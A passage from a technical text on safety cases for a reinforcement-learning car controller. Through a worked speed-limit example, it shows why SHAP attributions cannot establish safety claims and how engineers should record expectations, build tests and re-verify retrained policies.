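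After an update, the safety case needs to establish that the car is still acceptably safe. The usual claim, that the controller's reasons have not changed, is unhelpful because they may change for the better. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat Stage 6 for every update, and Jia and colleagues add that engineers should generate the explanations again. For a small controller, engineers can run the old and new policies on the same million states and list those where the commands differ by more than, say, 0.5 m/s². Attribution can help them find what these states have in common. They should use the same reference set for both versions.

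The manufacturer can test the last claim before selling any cars. It could simulate 20 incidents with known causes, such as a wrong limit in the map, a false radar detection, a fault in the policy or an intervention by the monitor. Investigators would receive only the records that a real car would store. Even if they identified all 20 causes correctly, their error rate for similar incidents could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That result is modest, but the exercise tests the claim directly, unlike a SHAP diagram of a past incident.

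### Sensible attributions and a car at 89 km/h

Suppose the manufacturer writes, "On the test route, the policy braked because of the lower limit ahead, so the car will not exceed the limit." A simple policy shows why the second claim does not follow from the first. It brakes at 2.5 m/s² whenever the car is less than 100 m from the next sign and moving faster than that sign's limit. Otherwise, it holds the car's speed.

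On the test route, the limit drops from 100 to 60 km/h. Braking takes 99 m, so the car reaches 60 km/h just before the sign. Elsewhere in the ODD, the limit drops from 120 to 60 km/h. The policy brakes equally hard from the same distance, and the car passes the sign at

√(33.3² − 2 × 2.5 × 100) = 24.7 m/s, or 89 km/h

An engineer calculates SHAP values for both approaches when the sign is 90 m away. The reference state is a car that has just joined a motorway at 50 km/h, with a 120 km/h sign 150 m ahead. The policy brakes only when the speed, the next limit and the distance all have their actual values, so each receives a third of the credit.

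| | Limit drops from 100 to 60 km/h | Limit drops from 120 to 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the car's speed | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Share of the next limit | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Share of the distance | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Command (m/s²) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Speed at the sign | 60 km/h | 89 km/h |

The attributions for the two cars are correct, sensible and identical, but one car keeps to the speed limit and the other exceeds it by 29 km/h. Adding the second road to the attribution study would therefore not have revealed the problem, although a single simulated drive on that road would have.

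The manufacturer's argument holds only if this braking is strong enough, and begins early enough, for every drop in the speed limit within the ODD. Evidence for this must come from calculations, tests or a proof. Once the manufacturer has that evidence, the attribution adds nothing to the argument about speeding. The limit that the car receives must also be the legal one.

With the monitor, the argument doesn't need the attribution. Slowing from 120 to 60 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 139 m, which is 11 m less than the 150 m preview. At 120 km/h the car covers those 11 m in a third of a second, so the monitor and brakes together must respond within that time. Engineers can measure this delay and the braking strength, and check the map against the signs. If one of these checks fails, they know which part of the argument no longer holds.

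### What an explanation has to record

An explanation meant to support a claim needs a record, so that an assessor can repeat the analysis and see whether it could have failed. The invented entry below supports the claim that the controller brakes for a sign only if the sign lowers the limit.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Exact Shapley values for two groups of inputs: the upcoming limits and the distances to them |
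| Reference set | For each state, the same state with no sign within 150 m |
| States sampled | 2,000 before a sign that lowers the limit and 2,000 before a sign that repeats it, at 50 to 120 km/h, with no car ahead |
| Fidelity result | In 97 of 100 simulated approaches to a lower limit, moving the sign 50 m further away delayed braking by 45 to 55 m |
| Software version | Policy 4.2, with its input scaling and the simulator version |
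| Expectation, written down beforehand | Before a sign that repeats the limit, the distances receive between −0.1 and +0.1 m/s² |
| Finding that would count against the controller | A share below −0.1 m/s² in any of these states |

Engineers need to record what they expect a SHAP diagram to show before they see it, because afterwards they can usually think of a reason why it makes sense. When Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk's results differed from what their specialists expected, it remained unclear whether the controller or the specialists were wrong. To prevent this, the last row specifies in advance which result the engineers must treat as a possible fault.

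The choice of reference also keeps the result easy to check. When a sign repeats the current limit, only the distance differs from the reference state, so the share of the distances is the command with the sign minus the command without it. Anyone can confirm this by running the policy twice.

### From an unexpected share to a new test

Suppose the expectation fails in 129 of the 2,000 states before a sign that repeats the current speed limit, where the explanation attributes an acceleration of about −1.2 m/s² to the distances. In all 129 states, the car is travelling above 100 km/h and is within 60 m of the sign. A car at 110 km/h that braked at this rate over the last 60 m would slow to about 101 km/h in two seconds, even though the limit stays the same.

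The monitor would allow this braking, so the engineers add "needless braking before a sign that repeats the limit" to the safety case as a hazard. They can't use the 129 states to estimate how often it would happen, because they sampled speeds and distances evenly rather than in the proportions found in traffic.

Next, the engineers write a test that runs complete simulated drives past repeated signs, for every limit in the ODD. It also runs each drive without the sign, and the car fails if it brakes more than 0.3 m/s² harder with the sign. If no drive fails, the 129 states may be ones the car never reaches by itself, and the engineers have to find out why before they dismiss the finding. If some drives fail, they look for the cause in the training records. They might find that every sign in training changed the limit, so the policy had never passed a repeated one.

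In AMLAS-RL, this takes them back to Stage 3. They add repeated signs to the training plan, train a new version and verify it again. The record for policy 4.2 does not count as evidence for the new version, so they repeat the analysis with the same states and expectation. They also keep the hazard and its test for all later versions, since retraining could bring the fault back.
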